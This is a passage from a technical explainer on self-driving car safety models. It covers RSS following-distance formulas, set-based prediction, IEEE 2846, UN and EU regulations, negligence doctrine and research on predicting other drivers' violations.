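| Response time of 1 second | 42.9 m | 2.9 |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 59.3 m | 4.0 |
| Ego vehicle can always brake at 8 m/s² | 10.8 m | 0.7 |

At this speed, an extra half second of response time adds more to the gap than assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly. That changes on faster roads, because the last term grows with the square of the speed. At 30 m/s, assuming an instant stop adds 56 m to the gap. Response time also matters if some of the driving software runs on remote computers, which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines. In the example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 m.

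### What RSS requires when others misbehave

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the ego vehicle must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b or harder, and stay stopped if it comes to a halt, until the gap is safe again.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The ego vehicle starts with a safe gap. When the gap shrinks to d, the vehicle has just enough room for the proper response, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined d that way. The vehicle therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

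When several cars are nearby, the ego vehicle calculates the response each one requires and follows the strictest requirement. This works only because the requirements never conflict. If the ego vehicle also had to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, so RSS doesn't require it to speed up. RSS limits how hard a car may brake, but within that limit it doesn't account for a driver following too closely. Cruise's and Zoox's cars contributed to collisions in this situation, so RSS omits a known hazard of braking.

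If a neighbouring car cuts in with too little room, its driver has the main duty to respond and must stop moving sideways. If the driver keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the self-driving car to brake or move over, provided this doesn't break its duties to a third car. To plan the manoeuvre, the self-driving car assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate.

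RSS treats a green light as priority over crossing traffic, and a driver with priority may drive normally as long as crossing drivers could still stop before reaching that driver's path. In the example, a crossing driver at 15 m/s needs 42 m to stop, allowing for the response time. Once she is closer than 42 m, she has half a second to start braking at 4 m/s² or more. If she continues at a steady speed, she breaks the rule from 34 m away, 2.3 seconds before she reaches the ego vehicle's path. If the ego vehicle is also travelling at 15 m/s and is 34 m from her path, it can avoid the crash by braking at 8 m/s² after half a second, which stops it within 22 m.

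This early warning would produce false alarms. A driver who stops firmly, at 6 m/s², can wait until she is 19 m away to start braking, so the ego vehicle would sometimes brake for someone who was about to stop anyway.

RSS applies the same reasoning to pedestrians. If a pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed. The car must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop. If it is too close to stop and hits her, RSS doesn't hold it responsible. This rule doesn't require the car to slow down for a child playing at the kerb, though a careful driver would.

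### Predicting every lawful position

RSS mostly specifies how the ego vehicle must respond. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) instead computes everywhere each road user could legally reach over the next few seconds. The ego vehicle may only follow a path that avoids all of these areas.

The prediction is based on a list of assumptions about other cars, most of them from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic or from physics. By default, the software assumes that another car accelerates or brakes at no more than 8 m/s², doesn't reverse, stays on the road, and keeps out of oncoming lanes and any part of an intersection where others have priority. It also assumes that the car drives at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit, which allows for ordinary speeding. The software computes the reachable area under separate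 groups of assumptions and keeps only the overlap. Leaving out a traffic rule can only make this area larger, so an incomplete list makes the self-driving car more cautious.

For example, under these assumptions, an oncoming car doing 50 km/h on a road with that limit will be between 10 and 16 m further on after one second. After three seconds the range is 12 to 49 m, because the driver may have braked to a stop or accelerated to 60 km/h. The software also places "phantom" road users at the edges of what the sensors can see and assigns them the full range of speeds the assumptions permit.

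*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes software that uses formal methods to check each planned path while the car is driving. Koschi and Althoff used this approach in a parking-lot test in November 2018, in a BMW travelling at 2 m/s. Every plan ended in a stop, so when a pedestrian blocked the way and the software couldn't verify a new plan, the car carried out the last verified one and stopped. Pek and a co-author wrote that such methods weren't ready for general use, partly because they were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, and because many had no alternative plan for unsafe situations.

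The prediction changes when a road user breaks one of the assumptions. If a driver is doing 1.4 times the speed limit, the software raises that driver's assumed maximum speed to 1.5 times the limit. If a driver enters an oncoming lane, the software stops assuming that driver will stay out of oncoming lanes. According to CommonRoad's web page for its prediction tool, *SPOT*, these changes enlarge the area the driver might occupy and leave less room for the self-driving car.

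Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction method on public roads in March 2019, on four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The software made about 164,000 predictions for detected road users. It had to raise the speeding allowance in only 0.21 percent of the predictions for motor vehicles, which suggests that a tolerance of 20 percent covers most everyday speeding. It had to drop the assumption that road users stay on the road in 2.27 percent of predictions for motor vehicles and 31 percent of those for cyclists. Most violations of the assumptions came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a missing route for a cyclist.

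The team planned the self-driving car's paths afterwards from the recordings, because the authorities hadn't yet approved letting the software drive. The tests therefore show that the prediction is fast enough, averaging about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle, and that it usually leaves room for a path, but they don't show how the car would have driven.

### Why red lights are harder

Updating the prediction after a violation works for speeding, because someone who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in two seconds. Gressenbuch and Althoff objected that the update could come too late when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly. Althoff co-wrote both papers, so he was criticizing his own group's method.

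The published method checks whether a road user is breaking an assumption at the current moment. A driver approaching a red light breaks none until she enters the intersection. Until then, the method predicts that she will stay out of the ego vehicle's path, even if she is 10 m from the intersection and would need 14 m to stop at the model's maximum braking. If the edge of the intersection is 5 m from the ego vehicle's path and she is driving at 15 m/s, she reaches that path a third of a second after entering.

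Koschi and Althoff had already suggested a partial answer, in which the car keeps a fail-safe plan ready and, if a collision becomes inevitable, switches to a mode that reduces the harm. But a fail-safe plan checked only against lawful behaviour doesn't allow for the driver running the light, so this approach does more to support the claim that the ego vehicle didn't cause the crash than to protect its passengers.

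The software could do better by checking whether the approaching driver can still stop. If it assumes she can brake at up to 8 m/s², it can tell that she won't stop when she is 14 m from the intersection, about 0.9 seconds before she enters. If it assumes a limit of 4 m/s², it can warn at 28 m, about 1.9 seconds before she enters. The lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. RSS uses a similar check and has the same trade-off. Such checks don't help much with a driver who slows for the light and then changes her mind. Gressenbuch and Althoff instead trained neural networks to predict violations, but these predictions lack the kind of guarantee that set-based prediction offers.

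### What the proofs guarantee

A safety proof of this kind shows that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision if other road users behave as assumed. If they don't, the proof no longer applies, although the vehicle may still have enough room to avoid a crash.

How much this matters depends on the assumption. The following-distance proof assumes only that the car ahead won't reverse or brake harder than c, which is nearly always true. The intersection guarantee assumes that crossing drivers stop at red lights, which is false much more often. Mobileye's claim that crashes would disappear altogether assumes that everyone complies, as the follow-up paper *Vision Zero* (2019) states. Drivers on German motorways are far from meeting this condition, since more than a third followed too closely even by a lenient formula.

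RSS also covers wrong-way driving, but it assumes the wrong-way driver will brake. If two cars approach each other at 15 m/s, and the wrong-way driver brakes at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 67 m. If the wrong-way driver doesn't brake, they will hit the ego vehicle even after it has stopped, unless it can get out of the way. In a case of this kind, an SUV struck a slowing Waymo in Los Angeles in September 2026.

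The models therefore do not guarantee that a car will never crash. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes RSS as guaranteeing that the car never causes an accident, and notes that Althoff's predictions leave out behaviour that would make the other party solely responsible. According to the paper, such guarantees cover one or two seconds.

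*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS is safe for cars following one another, and translated the model into code in a way that preserves the proof. The proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the model's assumptions could still be false. The same project derived monitors from the model that measure how well simulated driving agrees with it, so engineers can find out when an assumption fails.

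Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the RSS formula misses some collisions. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, but if the car behind has better brakes, it can hit the car in front before either has stopped. Koopman and Osyk worked at Edge Case Research, a safety company, and Weast at Intel, Mobileye's parent company.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² while the car ahead can brake at only 4 m/s². With the earlier response time and acceleration, the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the ego vehicle gains 0.9 m on the car ahead during the response time and another 1.5 m before it slows to the same speed, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 m. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest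 braking of the car ahead. Software that used the formula without checking that condition could still calculate too short a gap.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the true values of b and c. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. The ego vehicle may brake less hard than expected because of worn tyres, hot or wet brakes, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up some of the grip. On a snowy road where the ego vehicle can brake at only 2 m/s² and a car with better tyres can brake at 4, the required gap at 15 m/s is 48 m instead of 28.

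### Choosing the numbers without blocking traffic

If engineers choose the worst plausible value for every parameter, the car becomes safer in theory but hard to use in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this problem and made usefulness one of their design goals. For instance, they rejected a rule that the self-driving car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because the car would rarely find such a gap in dense traffic.

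The table's following distances aren't extreme by American standards. Most drivers in the Waymo recordings left more than the 1.9 seconds in the basic example, but nearly half left less than three seconds, which is roughly what the formula requires for a one-second response time. If a self-driving car keeps the longer gap in dense traffic, other drivers will cut in, and the car will have to drop back each time.

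Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because these parameters determine what every driver may assume about the others. Standards bodies have taken up part of this. To accompany its standard IEEE 2846, IEEE (2023) published a white paper on how several safety models use reasonably foreseeable assumptions.

But a single set of values can't suit every road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies that fitted RSS to recorded driving and found that values matching average drivers could be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. It proposes using a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety margins to the surroundings. Koopman and colleagues had earlier suggested dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own proven parameters. With either approach, the guarantee depends on the car recognising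 its surroundings correctly, and would no longer apply if the car mistook ice for a wet road.

RSS also draws a sharp line between safe and dangerous. In the worked example, a car 28 m behind another may keep accelerating, while one 27 m behind must soon brake at 4 m/s² or more. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that, in testing, breaking the RSS distance doesn't mean a crash was close, because that distance can be longer than a car needs to avoid a collision in a near miss. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous situations and checks whether a reference driver would have avoided the crash. Its main reference is a fuzzy safety model, which brakes gradually as the risk rises, more like a human driver. It uses RSS as a secondary check on whether the verdict depends on the choice of model.

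Set-based prediction can be too cautious because the predicted areas grow quickly. In the earlier example, the oncoming car's possible positions covered 37 m after three seconds, and on a busy street such areas could leave the ego vehicle no safe path. Koschi and Althoff reply that an earlier study by their group found no excessive caution, and on their Munich drives the planner failed to find a safe path in only a few situations. In one of these, the software had no information that the ego vehicle had priority, so it had to allow for an oncoming car turning across its path. This suggests that the method relies heavily on traffic rules to stay usable.

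More recent work uses the sets more selectively. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and checks them against set-based predictions to rule out collisions. To check that the ego vehicle obeys rules such as keeping a safe distance, it uses only the most likely path of each surrounding vehicle. Its guarantee still holds only when other vehicles behave consistently with the assumed traffic rules.

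Worst-case assumptions slow a car down most easily when they concern hidden traffic, because a fast car could be behind every parked truck. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reduces this caution by using what the ego vehicle has already observed. For example, if a truck hides 20 m of a side road and the ego vehicle has watched both ends of that stretch for two seconds without seeing anyone enter or leave, a car moving at a steady 15 m/s would have come out within about 1.3 seconds, so anything still hidden must be slower or standing still. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test. It keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if some physically plausible path would have kept it out of sight in all earlier observations, then searches for the most dangerous thing that vehicle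 could do next.

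## What laws and standards require a car to foresee

The designers of RSS wanted regulators to set the assumptions behind its proofs, and regulators have set a few. European rules specify, for example, in which cut-ins a driverless car must avoid a collision. For most other misconduct, including red-light running, laws and standards require manufacturers to prepare for what is "reasonably foreseeable", or to match a careful human driver, and leave them to work out what that means.

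Companies follow IEEE and UL standards voluntarily, unless a contract or an authority requires them to. UN and EU vehicle regulations are binding because they work through type approval, in which an authority must certify a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it.

### IEEE 2846 and its missing numbers

The engineering association IEEE published its standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. The standard lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model such as RSS must make about other road users. Slides that the working group presented shortly before publication define reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

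To build its list, the working group started with common driving situations, such as following another vehicle, driving beside one or approaching an intersection. For each situation, it wrote down the quantities that describe how other road users can move, including speed, acceleration, braking, change of heading and response time. It kept those that could bring a road user closer to the ego vehicle and put a bound on each.

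When the ego vehicle follows another car, the model needs to assume only how hard the car ahead might brake. If a third car is behind the ego vehicle, the model must also assume that car's highest acceleration, lowest braking rate and longest response time. The standard is broader than RSS on this point.

In the intersection scenario, other road users may violate the right of way, for instance by driving against a signal. The list has no separate entry for red-light running, but the assumed limits on braking and response time cover it. Suppose the self-driving car has a green light and a crossing car is 40 m from its path, travelling at 15 m/s. If the developer assumes that the crossing driver responds within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the driver needs at most 36 m to stop, and the self-driving car can carry on. If the developer assumes only 2 m/s², the driver may need up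 to 64 m, and the self-driving car has to prepare for the driver to run the light. If the developer assumes that drivers may not brake at all, the car has to treat every approaching driver as a potential red-light runner.

The standard gives no values for any of these bounds, probably because the right ones vary with the place and the road. Published measurements also disagree. In the 30 documents covered by the working group's companion review, pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian 4 m from the ego vehicle's path reaches it in 2.7 seconds at the first speed and in 0.3 seconds at the second. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 40 m in the first case and 5 m in the second, and it needed 36 m to stop in the RSS example. A car that assumed the second speed everywhere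 would have to drive very slowly past every pedestrian.

Following the standard is limited evidence of safety. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the overall system is safe. A developer could set a sensible limit on another car's assumed braking, but the sensors might never detect that car. The standard also has no pass-or-fail criteria for its scenarios, so an assessor has little ground for rejecting a carelessly chosen value.

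IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, is a guide to choosing values for a safety model. According to IEEE (2025), it covers how to find values that suit the situation, update them as the situation develops, and check them by looking at what the model then does. The check could show a developer that a bound makes the car stop for every pedestrian, or lets it follow too closely, before the car does either in traffic. The updating step resembles how Koschi and Althoff's software raises the assumed top speed of a driver who is already speeding.

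An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user, according to IEEE's catalogue. In May, a status report (IEEE, 2026) said the approved draft was on sale and the formal edition was due in the summer. The group's voting members at that point were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, so several of the companies that decide what a car must assume also build the cars. Regulators occasionally attended as observers.

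### Bounds from three hours of traffic

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to estimate the values from recorded traffic. They used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their script treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for moments that matched four scenarios adapted from the standard, and recorded how the other road users moved. They used the most extreme value in each scenario as the bound.

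The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead in 328 cases was 2.0 m/s², and a car on a dry road can brake four or five times as hard. With 2.0 m/s² in the RSS example, the required gap at 15 m/s would be zero. Nobody in those cases had to make an emergency stop, so the bound describes calm traffic on one campus.

The figure for the driver behind has the opposite problem. The script set the minimum braking expected of a following driver to the lowest value it found, 0.0001 m/s², which is practically none. A self-driving car that relied on this bound could hardly ever brake with someone behind it.

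The figures for pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk look more useful, because they cover 1,464 cases. The fastest pedestrian moved at 8.2 m/s (30 km/h), close to a sprint, but a single extreme value may come from a tracking error or a mislabeled cyclist.

Certad and colleagues point out that some samples were too small, such as the three cases of a pedestrian walking ahead of a car. More data would help but would not settle where to set a bound, since the most extreme value tends to grow as the recordings get longer. An engineer has to choose a cutoff, such as the braking rate that one driver in 10,000 exceeds, based on how much risk is acceptable.

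### The UN's reference driver

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads and hand control back to a human when necessary. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*) allows up to 130 km/h.

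Under this regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This duty closely matches the fifth rule of RSS and has no exception for crashes that somebody else started. Another clause requires "anticipatory behaviour", for instance towards vehicles cutting in.

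The regulation's definitions don't include "reasonably foreseeable". To fill that gap, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes a numerical way to decide which collisions qualify. For "preventable", an annex offers guidance through two models of a competent and careful human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate the scenarios in which the system must avoid a crash from the unpreventable ones. The annex applies them when another car cuts in and when the car ahead suddenly brakes or leaves the lane.

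The first model describes a driver who can only brake. When a car in the next lane starts to move over, the driver ignores it until it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking takes a further 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). The driver treats the other car as a danger only if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

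Suppose a self-driving car is travelling 30 km/h faster than a car that begins to cut in. The model driver gets 9.6 m closer to that car before starting to brake, another 4.5 m while the braking builds up and another 2.4 m under full braking, or 16.5 m in total. If the gap was 20 m when the other car passed the 0.375 m mark, a crash would count as preventable and the system would have failed. If the gap was 12 m, the model driver would have crashed too, so the collision would count as unpreventable. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some of the crashes that count as unpreventable.

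This model driver is attentive but never anticipates. An experienced driver who sees a car in the next lane catching up with a slow lorry may ease off before that car changes lanes, while the model driver waits until the car has begun to move over. The guidance therefore judges collisions against a driver who doesn't meet the regulation's own clause on anticipation. Tight cut-ins aren't rare violations, judging by the lane changes that Esterle and colleagues counted.

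### What the EU requires of driverless cars

The EU has separate rules for vehicles that need no driver, such as robotaxis and shuttles within a set area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding in every member state. It defines operational safety to include the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by other road users, so a manufacturer's safety case must cover them.

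IEEE slides from January 2022 listed only two numerical assumptions that regulators had made about other traffic. One was the assumption in a German rule that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and the other was implicit in the UN regulation's definition of an emergency manoeuvre. The EU regulation added several more that August. The table shows those for conflicts on ordinary roads.

| What the other road user does | What the driverless car must do |
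|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
| Vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold, such as 0.94 seconds at a speed difference of 30 km/h |
| Pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, or cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

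Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In the cut-in example, 0.94 seconds corresponds to a gap of 7.9 m, measured when the other car is 30 cm into the driverless car's lane. The UN's model driver needs a gap of about 10 m at that moment, down from 16.5 m at the start of the cut-in, if the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s. A driverless car must therefore avoid some collisions that the model driver can't. It can do so because it reacts faster. The EU formula assumes gentler braking (6 m/s²) but allows only 0.1 seconds before braking begins.

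The duty towards pedestrians does not depend on who has right of way, so it covers a person who crosses against the light. But the 5 km/h limit is 1.4 m/s, which is below the average walking speeds in IEEE's review. If someone crosses faster than that and the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm, provided the manufacturer can show that this improves safety.

The regulation also sets how much room a driverless car must leave for drivers with priority when it turns. Ideally, those drivers shouldn't have to slow down. In dense traffic, the car may leave less room, as long as an oncoming driver could still stop with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 3 m/s². The calculation uses that driver's actual speed, so it accounts for speeding. In the Mesa left turn, the sedan 60 m away would need 64 m to stop from 35 mph and 87 m from 42 mph, so the ego vehicle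 would have to wait in both cases.

Another driver running a red light is not on the EU's minimum list of scenarios, so it falls under a general duty to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The regulation advises manufacturers not to limit the parameters of these scenarios to values already found in databases, which is sensible for violations too rare to appear in recordings. The regulation's examples of events include an oncoming vehicle encroaching on the car's lane. The car might respond by slowing, stopping or moving aside.

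A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation suggests an overall target of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation, with no exception for crashes that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had aimed for a rate a hundred times lower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the 2022 regulation. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the amendment provides the technical requirements for cars that park themselves.

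### Careful and competent drivers

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version is UN Regulation No. 185, which works through type approval, and the other is a global technical regulation under a separate treaty that includes the United States.

Regulation No. 185 requires a system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance, as summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, treats this driver as a general benchmark. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the benchmark, taking national differences into account, and may use a reference driver model, a list of behaviours or both. A company could use the UN's lane-keeping driver model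 or a more demanding one, such as Waymo's.

The new rules may require manufacturers to account for the kinds of violations by other people that their cars have already encountered. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, describes a requirement to investigate and report safety-relevant events and use the findings to refine the list of hazards. A manufacturer whose cars repeatedly encountered the same kind of violation would have trouble justifying a list that left it out.

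Accounts differ on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* projects a date about a month after adoption, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible, because Regulation No. 157 took effect seven months after adoption. National versions may be stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation that follows the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

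Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on ten draft principles, the government argues that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It rejected a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show statistically whether cars meet it.

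The third draft principle is that self-driving vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", but none of the ten principles mentions other people's rule violations. The tenth could even make violations harder to predict, because it says that data from human drivers should represent "GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such data is suitable for comparing a self-driving car with a good driver, but a prediction model also needs recordings of impaired, distracted and speeding drivers. The draft doesn't clearly separate these two uses.

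The consultation also reports that, when assessing lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner. This definition is easier to test than the words "careful and competent" alone. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gave 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reported that the UK government expects the full framework by late 2027.

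### American rules and UL 4600

American federal vehicle standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights, while state traffic codes govern driving. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comment on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Adoption by the UN doesn't make the draft American law. Under the treaty, each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating some or all of the regulation, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

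NHTSA can also act through its authority over safety defects. Cruise's recall notice listed wrong predictions about closely following vehicles as one cause of its cars' hard braking. Following too closely is the other driver's violation, but Cruise's failure to allow for it was still a defect in its software.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard under which the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so its protection against red-light runners depends on how seriously the developer and the assessor take that hazard.

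### When a human driver may trust others

Negligence law in the United States has long allowed a human driver to generally assume that others will obey the law until she knows, or should know, that they won't. California's standard jury instructions include such a rule. A driver with a green light needn't slow down merely because someone might run the red, but she can't ignore a car she sees approaching too fast to stop.

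German courts apply a similar principle of trust, the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*. Only a driver who obeys the rules may rely on others to do so, and only if nothing in the situation suggests that they won't. The principle doesn't cover violations so common that a conscientious driver would expect them. It also doesn't apply to children, elderly people and people who need help, for whom the StVO requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake. The pedestrian rule in RSS has no exception for these groups.

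English courts have given drivers less room to rely on others. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a bus with a green light hit a woman who stepped onto a crossing from in front of a stationary taxi. The House of Lords upheld the finding against the bus operator. Lord Uthwatt wrote that a driver need not anticipate every kind of folly, but may not ignore "the teachings of experience as to the form those follies commonly take".

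Self-driving cars have to meet a stricter standard than this in a few situations, such as the cut-ins that the EU formula covers. The legal test for trusting other drivers may be much the same for humans and machines, but still require more of a self-driving car because it has reason to doubt another driver sooner. It measures a crossing car's speed many times a second and can calculate when that car can no longer stop in time. A human driver who glances to the side may have only a rough impression that the car is coming fast.

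The operator of a large fleet also has recordings of violations that most human drivers never encounter. Under Lord Uthwatt's test, ignoring that experience would count against the operator. IEEE's definition supports the same conclusion, since such a fleet can measure how often very rare behaviour occurs. A company would then have to foresee more as its mileage grew.

Foreseeing a violation doesn't always oblige a driver to slow down for it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The same comparison, p × C against B, determines when a self-driving car should brake for a possible violation. A human driver can reasonably say that she had no idea what p was at a particular intersection, but an operator with years of recordings often could have estimated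 it. The operator would have to defend driving through the green light at normal speed by showing that the burden of slowing down there was greater than p × C.

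## Experiments in detecting and predicting violations

A self-driving car has to use a few seconds of sensor data on another car's position, speed and which lights are on to estimate the chance that its driver is about to commit a dangerous violation. Researchers have tested how well software can do this, mostly on motorway recordings, which are plentiful. Far fewer experiments deal with red lights, where a late warning does the most harm.

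### Speed and braking on the approach

When a car approaches a red light or a stop sign, the most useful cue is its required deceleration, the constant braking it would need to stop at the line from its present speed and distance:

a = v² / 2d

where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the line. A driver doing 10 m/s (22 mph) who is 20 m from the line needs 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking. If she keeps her speed, she needs 4 m/s² at 12.5 m and 6.25 m/s² at 8 m. The last figure is close to an emergency stop, and by then she is 0.8 seconds from the line.

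Software can issue a warning once the deceleration required to stop at the line passes a threshold. If a driver continues at speed v, the warning comes v / 2a seconds before she reaches the line, where a is the threshold. With a threshold of 4 m/s², that is 1.25 seconds at 10 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 15 m/s, so the warning comes earlier for faster drivers, who also do more damage.

The cue hardly works for rolling stops. A driver who has slowed to 2 m/s near a stop sign doesn't need to brake at 4 m/s² to stop at the line until she is half a metre from it, a quarter of a second before she crosses. Until then, her approach looks the same as that of a driver who is about to stop. The ego vehicle gets a little more time because she is moving slowly. If its path is 5 m beyond the line and she accelerates at 3 m/s², she takes another 1.3 seconds to reach it.

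A driver may also have a lawful reason for not braking. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) gives the example of a lane that allows drivers to go straight or turn right. If a car in that lane doesn't slow down when the light for going straight turns yellow, the driver is probably preparing to turn right. Software that ignored the lane's markings could wrongly predict that the driver will run the red light.

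### Drifting towards the next lane

A driver who changes lanes without signalling gives little warning before the car starts to move sideways. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so if it drifts at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. Because cars wander within their lanes, the UN's model driver ignores the first 0.375 m of sideways movement. Software that did the same would have slightly less than a second before the car reached the line.

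Predictors can do better by using more than the drift. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) uses the highD drone recordings of German motorways. Its software receives a car's speed and acceleration, both along the road and sideways, and the distances and relative speeds of up to six neighbouring vehicles, but not turn signals. At each moment it updates the probabilities that the driver will stay in the lane, move left or move right within a set time.

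The best version was right 99.5 percent of the time when predicting 1 second ahead, 95.2 percent at 4 seconds and 89.2 percent at 6 seconds. Lane changes made up half of the test examples, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. A simple alarm based on sideways speed was the least accurate method from 3 seconds on. Data about neighbouring vehicles helped most with the longer forecasts, probably because a driver catching up with a slow lorry has a reason to change lanes before she starts to move over. Most of that benefit remained when the researchers hid 80 percent of the neighbour data.

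The drone filmed on sunny days and from above, where no vehicle hides another. A car's own sensors have a worse view, so these accuracy figures are probably an upper limit for this method on the road. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) adds that most predictors forecast one vehicle at a time, while a car in dense traffic has to track several neighbours that react to one another.

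People are worse at anticipating lane changes than one might expect. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues asked 72 people to watch video clips from Spanish motorways, with one vehicle marked by a red box, and to press a key as soon as they noticed a lane change coming. On average, they pressed it 1.2 seconds after the manoeuvre had begun and 1.7 seconds before the vehicle was midway between the lanes.

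Viewers who answered sooner made more mistakes. They wrongly reported a lane change in nearly two out of ten cases where the vehicle stayed in its lane, often because it had moved a little within the lane. Drivers had signalled in 510 of the 615 lane changes, so viewers often had a turn signal to help them, unlike Kılınç and colleagues' software.

A forecast gives a self-driving car more time to respond, which helps if the forecast is right. In a simulation described in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), a forecast let the car respond about 2.5 seconds earlier and avoid a collision.

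### Reading turn signals

A turn signal can reveal a manoeuvre before the car moves, as when a parked car is about to pull out. Only a camera can read the signal. Radar and lidar can detect that a car is slowing or drifting, but they don't identify the colour of its lights, as Tammisetti, Stettinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Rear Car Signals for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

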